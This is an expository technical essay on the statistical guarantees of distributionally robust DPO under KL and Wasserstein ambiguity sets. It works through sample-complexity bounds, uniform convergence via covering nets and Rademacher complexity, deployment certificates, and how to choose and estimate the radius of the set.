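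Later work replaced the exponential with inverse powers of p_min. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a version in which the adversary has one budget per state, shared across all actions. An earlier bound by Yang and colleagues for that version was proportional to 1/(ρ²p²), where p is again a smallest probability. Li, Wang and Si reduce this factor to 1/p_min for every radius. The rate stated in their abstract looks better than the one in the theorem because it omits the factor 1/p_min, which appears only in the comparison with earlier results.

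Wang and colleagues go further for an adversary with a separate budget for each state and action. With S states, A actions, target accuracy ε and ρ ≤ 1, they find that a number of samples of order

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\big\{e^{2\rho/p_{\min}},\ 1+2\sqrt\rho/p_{\min},\ 2/p_{\min}\big\}+\sqrt\rho\,H\Big)$$

is enough, up to logarithms. For a very small radius the bracket is a constant, and robustness costs nothing beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. The proof works with the variance of the values under the worst-case transitions, much as the variance of $w$ replaced the range above. They also prove a lower limit that no algorithm can beat. For radii between 1/H and log(1/p_min), it is of order

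$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\max\Big\{1,\ \rho\,e^{\rho}H,\ \frac{\rho^2}{H\,p_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

The bound here still depends exponentially on the radius $\rho$, though $e^\rho$ is smaller than 1/p_min in this range. It also still depends on p_min. The upper and lower bounds agree in some regimes and differ by a factor of up to H or 1/(H p_min) in others, so exactly how much more data KL robustness requires is still an open question.

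These results weaken Xu and colleagues' defence of their constant. They call the exponential a characteristic of KL sets, citing Hu and Hong's proposition and the robust reinforcement learning literature. The proposition, as they restate it, gives the condition for the best τ to be 0, but no lower bound on the estimation error. Later work in the robust reinforcement learning literature has found that exp(H) came from the method of proof.

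The replacement doesn't carry over directly to preference data. In a problem with finitely many states, p_min may be 0.01 or 0.001. Among free-text prompts and responses, the smallest positive probability of a pair is so close to 0 that a bound proportional to 1/p_min would be far worse than the exponential one, which stays finite for any distribution. The size of the exponential depends mostly on βB. At τ = 0.3, $e^{K/\tau}$ is 21 for K = 0.91 and about 650,000 for K = 4.02. The variance of the adversary's weights is a better guide than either constant, and one can estimate it from the sample. That estimate is least reliable when the sample contains none of the rare high-loss pairs, because the weights then look nearly equal while the error is at its largest.

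## Making the bound hold for every policy at once

The bounds so far apply to a policy chosen without looking at the data. A learner, however, computes the empirical worst-case loss of many policies and keeps the one with the lowest. This favours both policies whose true loss is low and policies whose loss the sample happens to understate.

If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the share of heads is within 0.136 of one half with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so more than 63 heads would fall outside the bound. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed 100 times each, the coin with the most heads will typically show about 66, and in 96 per cent of such experiments it will show at least 64. The 95 per cent bound is valid for any coin chosen before the tosses, but it nearly always fails for a coin chosen afterwards because it had the most heads.

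The remedy is the union bound, according to which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each coin's bound fails with probability at most 0.05/1,000, then all 1,000 bounds hold together with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The margin grows only from 0.136 to 0.230, because Hoeffding's bound depends on the permitted failure probability through a logarithm.

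This would fail with infinitely many independent coins, since some coin would show 100 heads. There are also infinitely many policies, but they aren't independent. Two log-linear policies with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal losses on every preference pair, so a finite set of policies can represent all of them.

### Where the proof needs more than a fixed policy

To show that the learned policy $\hat\theta_n$ is nearly as good as the robust optimum, one splits the excess worst-case loss into three parts:

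$$L(\hat\theta_n)-L(\theta^{\rm rob})=\big[L(\hat\theta_n)-L_n(\hat\theta_n)\big]+\big[L_n(\hat\theta_n)-L_n(\theta^{\rm rob})\big]+\big[L_n(\theta^{\rm rob})-L(\theta^{\rm rob})\big].$$

The middle part is at most 0, because $\hat\theta_n$ minimises $L_n$. The last part concerns $\theta^{\rm rob}$, which depends only on $P^\circ$, so the pointwise bound covers it. The first part concerns $\hat\theta_n$, which depends on the sample, so the pointwise bound does not cover it.

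Xu and colleagues use the same bound for the first and last parts. Their Lemma 9, on the Wasserstein loss, begins "Fix any θ", but the proof of their theorem applies it at the learned parameter. The lemma's claim for all dual variables η at once also doesn't follow from a common ceiling K, since the 1,000 coins share a ceiling too. Lemma 13, on the KL loss, also fixes θ and has the same gap for τ.

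Sahu and Wells object to this step for both the dual variable and the policy. To close the gap, they prove a uniform bound, which holds for all policies and dual variables at once. They also name an alternative, algorithmic stability, which means showing that replacing a single data point hardly changes the learned policy.

Fang and colleagues make the same point about robust optimisation in general. They consider a separate ambiguity set for each decision, where each set contains the true distribution with high probability. The same guarantee doesn't hold for the decision the optimiser selects, because the optimiser uses the same sample that defined the sets. The objection to the DPO proofs is therefore sound, but the step it targets can be repaired without changing the exponent of n.

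### A net of representative policies

Sahu and Wells make the bound hold for every policy at once for their own squared-error loss. In their conclusion, they conjecture that a similar analysis works for DPO if one can verify the covering conditions and strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A bound on the loss deviation needs only the covering conditions, and these are easy to check for log-linear policies.

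Start with how fast the loss can change. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is the feature difference $\psi(s,a^1)-\psi(s,a^2)$, multiplied by β and by a number between −1 and 1. The feature difference has length at most 2, so

$$|\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta')|\ \le\ 2\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\qquad\text{for every pair } z.$$

The loss ℓ is 2β-Lipschitz in θ, and so is its Wasserstein transform $\varphi_\eta(z;\theta)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z';\theta)-\eta\,d(z',z)^p\}$. Changing θ to θ′ moves the expression in braces by at most $2\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for every $z'$, so the supremum moves by at most that much. The worst-case losses L and $L_n$ are suprema of averages of ℓ, so they are also 2β-Lipschitz, and their difference is 4β-Lipschitz.

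Next, choose the representatives. An ε-net is a finite set of parameters such that every θ of length at most B lies within ε of one of them. To build one, keep adding points that are more than ε away from all earlier points until no more fit. Balls of radius ε/2 around these points don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that the net has at most

$$\Big(\frac{B+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\Big)^d=\Big(1+\frac{2B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d$$

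points. This is the covering number of the parameter set, up to the choice of construction, and it grows exponentially with the number of features d.

The dual variable η needs its own net over the interval from 0 to $K/\rho^p$. Sahu and Wells assume that the data space has a finite diameter D. Changing η by Δ then moves $\varphi_\eta$ by at most $D^p\Delta$, so an evenly spaced grid is enough. A finite diameter isn't necessary, though, because raising η penalises transport more heavily and $\varphi_\eta$ can only fall. The grid points can be chosen so that the expected value of $\varphi_\eta$ drops by at most $K/\sqrt n$ from each one to the next. The total drop can't exceed K, so about $\sqrt n$ points suffice. For any η between two neighbouring grid points, $\varphi_\eta$ lies between its values at those points. The grid may vary with θ, but for each θ it depends only on $P^\circ$, not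 on the data.

Now apply Hoeffding's inequality to every combination of a policy in the net and a value of η in its grid, and add up the failure probabilities. Writing m for the number of grid points, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_{\|\theta\|\le B}\big|L^W(\theta)-L^W_n(\theta)\big|\ \le\ K\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1+2B/\varepsilon)+\log(2m/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{K}{\sqrt n}+4\beta\varepsilon.$$

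The second term is the price of the gaps in the η grid and the third that of the gaps between policies. With $\varepsilon=K/(4\beta\sqrt n)$ the third term also equals $K/\sqrt n$, and the whole bound is of order

$$K\sqrt{\frac{d\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The rate in n is the same as for one fixed policy, apart from the logarithm, but the bound now also depends on d. The dual variable, where the original lemma also had an error, adds only about $\tfrac12\log n$ to a term of order $d\log n$.

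Sahu and Wells get a bound of this form with an upper limit on the squared loss in place of K. Their method trains in T rounds and collects a fresh batch in each, so a union bound over the rounds adds log T under the root. Fang and colleagues obtain the same structure for quite different ambiguity sets. Their result takes any pointwise inequality and replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/δ) plus the number of decision variables times a logarithm of the sample size. The pointwise inequality needn't assume independent data, and they treat the case of a Markov chain, in which each observation may depend on the one before. For bounded losses, this dependence widens the pointwise bound by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$, where r between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the influence of past observations fades. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1.7. Preference pairs from one labeller in a single sitting might depend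 on each other in a similar way.

### The same repair for KL sets

For KL sets the sample enters the dual through the function

$$G(\tau)=\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\tau}\big],$$

taken once under $P^\circ$ and once under $P_n$. The exponential looks like a threat to the Lipschitz constants, but it cancels. Differentiating G with respect to θ gives a weighted average of the gradients of the loss, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. No average of vectors of length at most 2β can be longer than 2β, so G is 2β-Lipschitz in θ for every τ.

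The derivative with respect to τ has a neat form too. It equals $-D_{\rm KL}(P_\tau\,\|\,P)$, where P is the distribution under which we take the expectation and $P_\tau$ is P reweighted by $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The logarithm of the weight ratio is at most K/τ, so the derivative lies between −K/τ and 0. If $\underline\tau$ is the lower limit on τ, then G is Lipschitz in τ with constant $K/\underline\tau$, and a grid with spacing $\underline\tau/\sqrt n$ on the interval from $\underline\tau$ to K/ρ keeps the error from the gaps below $K/\sqrt n$. It has about $m=K\sqrt n/(\rho\underline\tau)$ points. The union bound then gives

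$$\sup_{\|\theta\|\le B}\big|L^{\rm KL}(\theta)-L^{\rm KL}_n(\theta)\big|\ \le\ \underline\tau\big(e^{K/\underline\tau}-1\big)\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1+2B/\varepsilon)+\log(2m/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{K}{\sqrt n}+4\beta\varepsilon.$$

The exponential from the pointwise bound remains, now multiplied by the dimension factor. In the KL theorem of Sahu and Wells, the exponential is outside the square root and has the full loss ceiling in its exponent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. For policies close to the reference policy, one still has to measure τ relative to the spread of the losses.

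### What uniformity costs

For β = 0.1, B = 1, K = 0.91, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000 preference pairs, the pointwise bound for a Wasserstein set is 0.0039 at a single η. With d = 100 features, the net has a spacing of 0.007 and contains up to $10^{244}$ policies. Making the bound hold for all of them at once raises it to 0.055, fourteen times the pointwise value.

| Features d | Policies in the net | Uniform bound | Multiple of the pointwise bound |
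|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 0.022 | 6 |
| 100 | 10²⁴⁴ | 0.055 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴⁴⁴ | 0.16 | 41 |
| 4,096 | about 10¹⁰⁰¹¹ | 0.32 | 81 |

At these settings, the loss on any pair lies between 0.51 and 0.91 and the reference policy's loss is 0.69, so no policy can improve on the reference by more than 0.18. An error of 0.055 is nearly a third of that, and the error at 1,000 features is almost as large as the full 0.18. Reducing the uniform bound at d = 100 to 0.0039 takes about 28 million pairs.

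Some of this is slack, because the transform $\varphi_\eta$ can't fall below the smallest possible loss. Its range therefore has width 4βB = 0.4 instead of K = 0.91, and using the true width would cut the main term by more than half. The gain nearly disappears for larger βB. At B = 10, the width is 4.00 and K is 4.02.

Bounding the excess worst-case loss requires the uniform bound only once. The pointwise bound is enough for the part that concerns $\theta^{\rm rob}$, so the total at d = 100 is about 0.059. The excess-risk theorem of Fang and colleagues also combines one pointwise term for the best decision with one uniform term for the chosen decision.

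Sahu and Wells's second complaint is that bounds like those of Xu and colleagues omit the dimension d only because the dependence is contained in the coverage constant λ, the lower bound on how much the feature differences vary in every direction. A short calculation supports their argument. The eigenvalues of the feature differences' covariance matrix add up to at most 4, the maximum average squared length of those differences. The smallest of the d eigenvalues is therefore at most 4/d, and so is λ. A bound on the squared parameter error with λ in the denominator then grows at least in proportion to d.

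The calculation also applies to their own theorem. They say they make the dimensional dependence explicit throughout, and their bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ on the squared parameter error does contain $\sqrt{d\log n}$, but it also has the coverage constant in the denominator. With features of length at most 1, the squared parameter error in that bound grows at least like $d^{3/2}$. They describe the rate as order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which treats the coverage constant as if it didn't change with $d$. They also credit Xu and colleagues with a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$, although Xu and colleagues' theorem has no explicit $d$.

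### Does the number of features have to appear?

Counting the points of a net is a crude way to measure a class of policies, because it treats neighbouring policies as separate coins. Rademacher complexity measures more directly how far a choice made after seeing the data can mislead. Draw n random signs $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

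The signs are pure noise, so this quantity measures how well the best function in the class can match noise. The expected largest gap between true and sample averages over the class is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. For functions whose range has width R, the largest gap in either direction is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) + R\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

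One way to bound the complexity is Dudley's entropy integral, which Sahu and Wells list among their tools. It combines nets of every spacing, from coarse to fine:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\ \le\ \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{r/2}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du,$$

where N(u) is the number of functions in a net of spacing u and r is the largest distance from a chosen central function. For the Wasserstein transform at a fixed η, $N(u)\le(1+4\beta B/u)^d$ and r = 2βB. The integral is finite and proportional to $\sqrt d$, so the bound is of order $\beta B\sqrt{d/n}$ without the factor log n. In practice this is no gain. At d = 100 and n = 100,000, twice the complexity bound comes to about 0.12, more than double the figure from the single net. The constant 12 outweighs the logarithm at any sample size that anyone could collect.

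The integral requires a bounded loss but does not restrict the radius, so it applies even when the radius stays fixed as n grows. Some other Wasserstein guarantees restrict the data instead. Fang and colleagues list Lee and Raginsky (2018) and Gao (2023) among the works with sharper Wasserstein guarantees. They observe that Gao relies on a condition linking transport distance to information, which rules out heavy tails. The classical guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn requires the raw data to have a finite exponential moment. With log-linear policies, the bounds above need neither condition because the loss is at most K.

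A different property of Rademacher complexity removes d altogether for KL sets. Suppose each function in a class is a fixed curve applied to a score. If the curve is nowhere steeper than c, the complexity is at most c times that of the scores. This is the contraction lemma. The scores here are linear in θ, and for a parameter ball of radius B their complexity is at most

$$B\;\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\big(\psi(s_i,a_i^1)-\psi(s_i,a_i^2)\big)\Big\|\ \le\ \frac{2B}{\sqrt n},$$

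whatever the number of features. The right-hand side has no d because the length of a sum of n vectors with random signs depends on their lengths and not on the dimension of the space. The DPO loss is a curve of steepness at most β, so for ordinary DPO all policies together satisfy the bound

$$\frac{4\beta B}{\sqrt n}+K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.0052, barely more than the 0.0039 for a single policy. The KL dual needs averages of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, which is again a curve applied to the score, of steepness at most $(\beta/\tau)e^{K/\tau}$. For a fixed τ the uniform bound is

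$$\frac{4\beta B\,e^{K/\tau}}{\sqrt n}+\tau\big(e^{K/\tau}-1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and a grid over τ adds a logarithm to the second term. At τ = K and d = 100 this comes to 0.010, where the net of policies gives 0.086. For KL sets, then, the factor d in the loss bound comes from the proof. The same holds for the squared-error method of Sahu and Wells, since the squared error is also a curve applied to a linear score. Dimension can still enter the parameter error through the coverage constant.

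Contraction doesn't work for Wasserstein sets in general, because $\varphi_\eta(z;\theta)$ depends on the scores of all the pairs to which the adversary might move z. In the worst case the factor $\sqrt d$ can't be avoided. Suppose the data consist of m equally likely pairs whose two responses have the same features, so that every policy has a loss of log 2 on each pair. Suppose also that for every subset S of these pairs there is one unobserved pair $v_S$ at distance 1 from the members of S, and that all other distances are 2. If d is about five times m, the feature space has room for $2^m$ directions at least 60 degrees apart, one for each $v_S$. Then for each S there is a policy that raises the loss a lot on $v_S$ and at most half as much on any other unobserved pair.

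Against that policy, with p = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the adversary first moves the pairs in S to $v_S$ at a transport cost of 1 per unit of weight, then spends the rest of its budget on the other pairs at a cost of 2. If S has weight q, with q at most ρ, the adversary moves a total weight of (ρ + q)/2. The estimated worst-case loss is thus wrong whenever the sample gives S the wrong weight. One of the $2^m$ subsets always consists of exactly the pairs that the sample underrepresents, and its sample weight is too low by about $0.4\sqrt{m/n}$. The estimated worst-case loss of the matching policy is therefore too low by an amount of the same order, $\sqrt{d/n}$.

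This metric is contrived, and the factor d disappears again under some others. If all distinct pairs are the same distance apart, for example, $\varphi_\eta$ is the larger of the pair's own loss and a number that doesn't depend on the pair, which removes d. It is unclear where a realistic metric on prompts and responses falls between these two cases. A bound without d for Wasserstein DPO would have to use some property of the metric, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells assume one that would be enough.

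### Neural policies

The covering argument formally extends to smooth neural networks, as Xu and colleagues and Sahu and Wells claim. If the network's output changes by at most G per unit change in its parameters, the loss is 2βG-Lipschitz. A larger G requires a finer net, but this adds only log G per parameter to the logarithm of the net's size. However, the number of parameters replaces d. Even with G = B = 1, a network with a billion parameters would need about 2 trillion preference pairs to reach the error of 0.055 that a model with 100 features reaches with 100,000. Xu and colleagues fine-tune models with one to eight billion parameters, so the extended bound is too loose to be informative for their experiments.

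For ordinary DPO and the KL version, contraction gives a bound that depends on the Rademacher complexity of the network's scores instead of the parameter count. This complexity could be small even for a very large network if training restricts what the network can express. But a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels on n pairs can also match random signs on them, so its complexity is as large as the range of its scores and the bound is again vacuous.

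Testing a trained policy on fresh data avoids the difficulty, because the policy was chosen without using those data. The pointwise bound then applies whatever the policy's architecture, as long as its loss has a known ceiling. If the developer compares 20 trained versions on the fresh data, the union bound covers 20 policies and adds only log 20 under the root. Such a test can certify that a finished policy's worst-case loss is low, but it doesn't show how much lower the robust optimum's loss would have been. The test is also much easier for KL sets, where the empirical worst case can be computed from the losses on the held-out pairs alone, than for Wasserstein sets, where computing it requires a search over every prompt and response that the adversary could substitute.

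## The radius and what the guarantee says about a deployed policy

A developer has trained a policy on n preference pairs and will release it to users whose comparisons follow some distribution Q. The uniform bound supports a certificate for that release. If Q lies within ρ of $P^\circ$, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\hat\theta_n)]\ \le\ L(\hat\theta_n)\ \le\ L_n(\hat\theta_n)+\Delta_n,$$

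where $\Delta_n$ is the uniform deviation bound. The first inequality is the definition of the supremum, and the second is the uniform bound at $\hat\theta_n$. The right-hand side contains only quantities that the developer can compute, at least in principle.

This argument doesn't require strong convexity, a coverage condition or a rate for the parameter error, and $\hat\theta_n$ doesn't have to minimise the empirical worst-case loss. If the optimiser stops early, $L_n(\hat\theta_n)$ is larger and the certificate is weaker, but it still holds. It also holds for every Q in the ambiguity set at once, so a developer can apply it to ten countries whose distributions lie in the set without correcting for multiple comparisons.

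The certificate is useful if it is below 0.693, the loss of the untrained reference policy under any distribution. For the pay-rise prompt with a KL radius of 0.023, the robust policy has a worst-case loss of 0.673. With 100,000 pairs, β = 0.1 and B = 1, the uniform KL deviation was about 0.010, which gives a certificate of about 0.683, only about 0.01 below the reference loss. The Wasserstein deviation for 100 features was 0.055, so the empirical worst-case loss would have to be below 0.638 for that certificate to be useful.

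*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) restates the older kind of certificate, which requires the ball around the data to contain $P^\circ$ and guarantees nothing for users who differ from the labellers. To cover a shift of size ρ as well, that ball would need a radius of ρ plus the distance between $P_n$ and $P^\circ$. The certificate above does not need this larger radius.

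The guarantee's weak point is the premise that Q lies in the set, which nobody can check from the training pairs. For KL sets the premise is also demanding, because a change in the mix of prompts can produce a large divergence even if nobody's taste has changed. Suppose a subject accounts for one in a thousand of the labellers' prompts but a fifth of the users' prompts. The KL divergence from the labellers to the users is then at least 0.88, more than four times the 0.19 for the reversed majority in the pay-rise example.

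### From parameters to behaviour

Unlike the certificate, a bound on the parameter error says something about the responses that a deployed policy writes itself. For one prompt, let $A(\theta)=\log\sum_a\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(s,a))$. The KL divergence between two log-linear policies is the gap between A and its tangent:

$$D_{\rm KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'})=A(\theta')-A(\theta)-\nabla A(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

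The second derivative of A in a unit direction v is the variance of v·ψ under the policy. As features have length at most 1, v·ψ lies between −1 and 1 and its variance is at most 1. Hence

$$D_{\rm KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'})\ \le\ \tfrac12\|\theta-\theta'\|^2.$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, by the square root of half the KL divergence. The total variation distance between the two policies is therefore at most $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta'\|$. For any reward between 0 and R, their expected rewards differ by at most

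$$\frac R2\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The constant can't be improved in general, since two responses with opposite unit features attain it in the limit of small differences. Sahu and Wells prove a similar lemma with a constant twice as large.

The bound holds for each prompt separately, so it holds for any distribution of prompts. It also holds for any reward in the range, including one that reflects the users' taste. If $\hat\theta_n$ is close to $\theta^{\rm rob}$, then every population gets almost the same reward from the learned policy as from the robust optimum.

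To keep the reward error below ε, the parameter error must be at most 2ε/R. The number of pairs needed grows like $(R/\varepsilon)^4$ at the slow rate, where the parameter error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, and like $(R/\varepsilon)^2$ at the fast rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

The constants matter at least as much. For Wasserstein sets, Xu and colleagues bound the squared parameter error by

$$\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

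where λ is the coverage constant and $\gamma=\beta^2e^{4\beta B}/(1+e^{4\beta B})^2$ is the smallest curvature of the DPO loss in its score. The worst-case loss then curves upwards by at least γλ in every direction, and the bound is twice the Hoeffding bound on the loss, divided by γλ/2. With β = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05, 100 features and the largest possible λ, 0.04, this theorem guarantees a reward error of at most 5 per cent of the range only with about 27 trillion preference pairs. The leading term of Sahu and Wells's fast-rate bound gives about 650 million pairs, but this figure omits a constant factor that they leave unspecified, and it holds only for a radius that shrinks like 1/n. At realistic sample sizes, the certificate on the loss can therefore be informative even though the guarantee on rewards is vacuous.

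### What robustness costs, however much data there is

These bounds concern the distance to the robust optimum, which may itself be a poor policy for the people who use it. The table illustrates this with the pay-rise prompt. It gives the average loss of three policies in populations that differ in the share who prefer the blunt reply. That share is 0.7 among the labellers and 0.4 among the users.

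| Share preferring the blunt reply | Ordinary DPO | Robust, KL radius 0.023 | Robust, KL radius 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.693 |

The smaller radius raises the loss by 0.022 if the population turns out to match the labellers', and lowers it by 0.023 if the share is 0.6. At a share of 0.4, which lies outside the set, it still lowers the loss by 0.111, but not below that of the reference. These figures assume unlimited data, so a larger sample would not reduce the 0.022 increase.

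A general bound on the distance between the two optima takes only a few lines. Write $L_0(\theta)$ for the average loss under $P^\circ$, with minimiser θ\*, and let G be the largest amount by which the worst-case loss exceeds it for any policy. Then

$$L_0(\theta^{\rm rob})\ \le\ L(\theta^{\rm rob})\ \le\ L(\theta^*)\ \le\ L_0(\theta^*)+G.$$

The robust optimum is therefore within G of the lowest ordinary loss. The ordinary loss also has a second derivative of at least γλ in every direction. It follows that

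$$\|\theta^{\rm rob}-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2G}{\gamma\lambda}.$$

In a Wasserstein set, if moving a pair by one unit changes its loss by at most Λ, then G ≤ Λρ. In a KL set, Pinsker's inequality keeps every distribution within a total variation distance of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ from $P^\circ$, so $G\le K\sqrt{\rho/2}$. This gives

$$\|\theta^{\rm rob}-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{\gamma\lambda}\,\rho\,\Lambda\quad\text{(Wasserstein)},\qquad \|\theta^{\rm rob}-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{\gamma\lambda}\,K\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2}}\quad\text{(KL)}.$$

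Neither bound depends on n. With a fixed radius, the learned policy converges to $\theta^{\rm rob}$ as n grows, but the gap between $\theta^{\rm rob}$ and θ\* does not shrink. The derivation needs coverage only under $P^\circ$, not under every distribution in the set.

For small radii these bounds are too pessimistic. A minimax theorem says that, as long as the adversary has a worst distribution to choose, the robust optimum is the ordinary optimum for some distribution P\* in the set. One can then compare average gradients instead of average losses. The gradient of the loss has length at most 2β, so for KL sets

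$$\|\theta^{\rm rob}-\theta^*\|\ \le\ \frac{1}{\gamma\lambda}\,\Big\|\mathbb E_{P^*}[\nabla\ell]-\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[\nabla\ell]\Big\|\ \le\ \frac{4\beta}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac\rho2},$$

with both gradients taken at $\theta^{\rm rob}$. The distance is now proportional to $\sqrt\rho$ instead of $\rho^{1/4}$. In a Wasserstein set it is proportional to ρ, provided that the gradient also changes at a limited rate as a pair moves. The pay-rise prompt follows this pattern. At a radius of 0.023 the robust score (times β) is 0.44 below the ordinary one, and at a quarter of that radius it is 0.23 below.

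### Fixed radii and radii that shrink

A fixed radius leaves a permanent gap. Much of the statistical literature instead lets the radius shrink as data accumulate, and so do Sahu and Wells in their fast-rate theorems. Their 2025 version lists how fast the radius may shrink if the set is to cover sampling error, and how fast it must shrink for their fast rate. The table shows the resulting radii for 100,000 pairs with all constants set to 1, alongside the distance from the labellers to the users in the pay-rise example. The Wasserstein row assumes ten dimensions and counts flipping a label as a distance of 1.

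| Ambiguity set | Radius to cover sampling error | Radius for the fast rate | Labellers to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1/n = 0.00001 | 1/n² = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.19 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/2) = 0.003 | 1/n = 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| Wasserstein | n^(−1/10) = 0.32 | 1/n = 0.00001 | 0.3 |

A total variation radius of 0.003 protects against a sample that happens to contain slightly too many people who like blunt replies, but not against a population in which 30 per cent of the answers are different. The Wasserstein radius of 0.32 is large enough for that shift only by coincidence. The radius is large because the distance between the sample and the true distribution is so hard to control in ten dimensions. Sahu and Wells write that, with the fast-rate radii, the robust solution behaves essentially like the ordinary one, and the ambiguity set can't be relied on to contain even $P^\circ$.

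The two coverage schedules that don't depend on the dimension also assume a modest, finite number of possible pairs. With free text, almost every pair in the sample is unique, so the total variation distance between $P_n$ and $P^\circ$ is close to 1 at any realistic sample size. If $P^\circ$ is continuous, this distance is exactly 1, no KL ball around $P_n$ contains $P^\circ$, and the divergence in the other direction, which the KL schedule uses, is infinite too. Sahu and Wells cite the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality for total variation, but that inequality bounds the gap between cumulative distribution functions, which can be small even when the total variation distance is 1.

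The 2025 version also conjectures that with any radius large enough to cover $P^\circ$, the parameter error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The gradient argument is evidence against this when the number of possible pairs, or of groups, is finite. A KL radius of order $1/n$ moves the optimum by order $n^{-1/2}$. The same argument around $P_n$ puts the empirical robust solution within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the ordinary DPO solution, which is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of θ\*. Covering the sampling error therefore doesn't worsen the exponent. Fang and colleagues have a compatible result for their own sets. With a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, the robust solution keeps its out-of-sample guarantee, and its excess loss shrinks as fast as without robustness, up to logarithmic factors.

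For preference shift, however, the radius must stay as large as the shift. Xu and colleagues prove their theorems for a fixed radius, but the gradient penalty they use in training approximates the Wasserstein problem only for radii of order $n^{-1/2}$.

A large fixed radius can also violate a main assumption of the theorems on parameters, which require coverage for every distribution in the set. Let v be the direction in which the feature differences vary least under $P^\circ$. Moving each pair to one with no feature difference along v removes that variation. If the metric includes the length of the change in feature difference, as the one discussed below does, the new distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of $P^\circ$, for p = 1 or 2, of at most the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, and hence at most $2/\sqrt d$. With 100 features, a radius of 0.2 is enough to include this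 distribution, provided that the data space contains such pairs. Coverage would then fail at the radius of 0.3 that admits the pay-rise users, although the certificate at the start of this section would be unaffected.

### How far apart are two preference pairs?

A Wasserstein radius means little without a sensible metric, and Zhu and colleagues count a mis-specified transport cost among the choices that determine whether such methods succeed or fail. For preference pairs, Sahu and Wells propose

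$$d(z,z')=\|\Delta\psi-\Delta\psi'\|+|\Delta r-\Delta r'|+|y-y'|,$$

where Δψ is the difference between the features of the two responses, Δr is the difference between their rewards under a proxy reward model, and y is the label. The three terms correspond to replacing a response with a similar one, to errors in the proxy reward and to relabelling. They intend two pairs to be close exactly when an expert would find the preference information in them almost identical.

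With this cost, a radius of 0.3 lets the adversary flip 30 per cent of the labels, shift every feature difference by 0.3, or mix the two. A developer who is concerned only about changes in taste therefore still gets a policy that hedges against odd responses. The worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most 4βBρ, because flipping a label changes the loss by at most 4βB and moving the features by one unit changes it by at most 2βB. At β = 0.1, B = 1 and ρ = 0.3, this bound is 0.12, which is two thirds of 0.18, the most any policy could improve on the reference at these settings.

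The distance formula does not include the prompt itself. A pair about pay rises and a pair about car repairs are at distance zero if their feature differences, reward differences and labels agree. This simplifies the proof, because the loss depends on nothing else, but it makes similarity depend on the feature map. An embedding may put "take this with food" very close to "never take this with food", and the adversary could then swap one for the other using very little of the radius. Whether such a swap represents a plausible change in the population is an empirical question, so far unresolved in the theory.

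### Estimating the radius

A developer who has some comparisons from the future users can estimate the shift directly for a single number, but not for whole distributions of text. A thousand answers to the pay-rise prompt determine the users' share to within about 0.03, and the KL divergence between two shares is a short calculation. But two samples of text with no pair in common have infinite KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance between samples converges too slowly to the true distance in high dimensions.

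A more practical question is which radius makes the certificate hold. Guo distinguishes a set that contains the true distribution from one whose certificate is correct for the task, and the second can have a smaller radius. He notes that the radius from general concentration theory is safe but ignores the geometry of the observed data. He instead predicts a radius from features of the problem, then corrects it on held-out cases. In his experiments on inventory and investment problems, the corrected sets could make decisions more reliable, but they didn't consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

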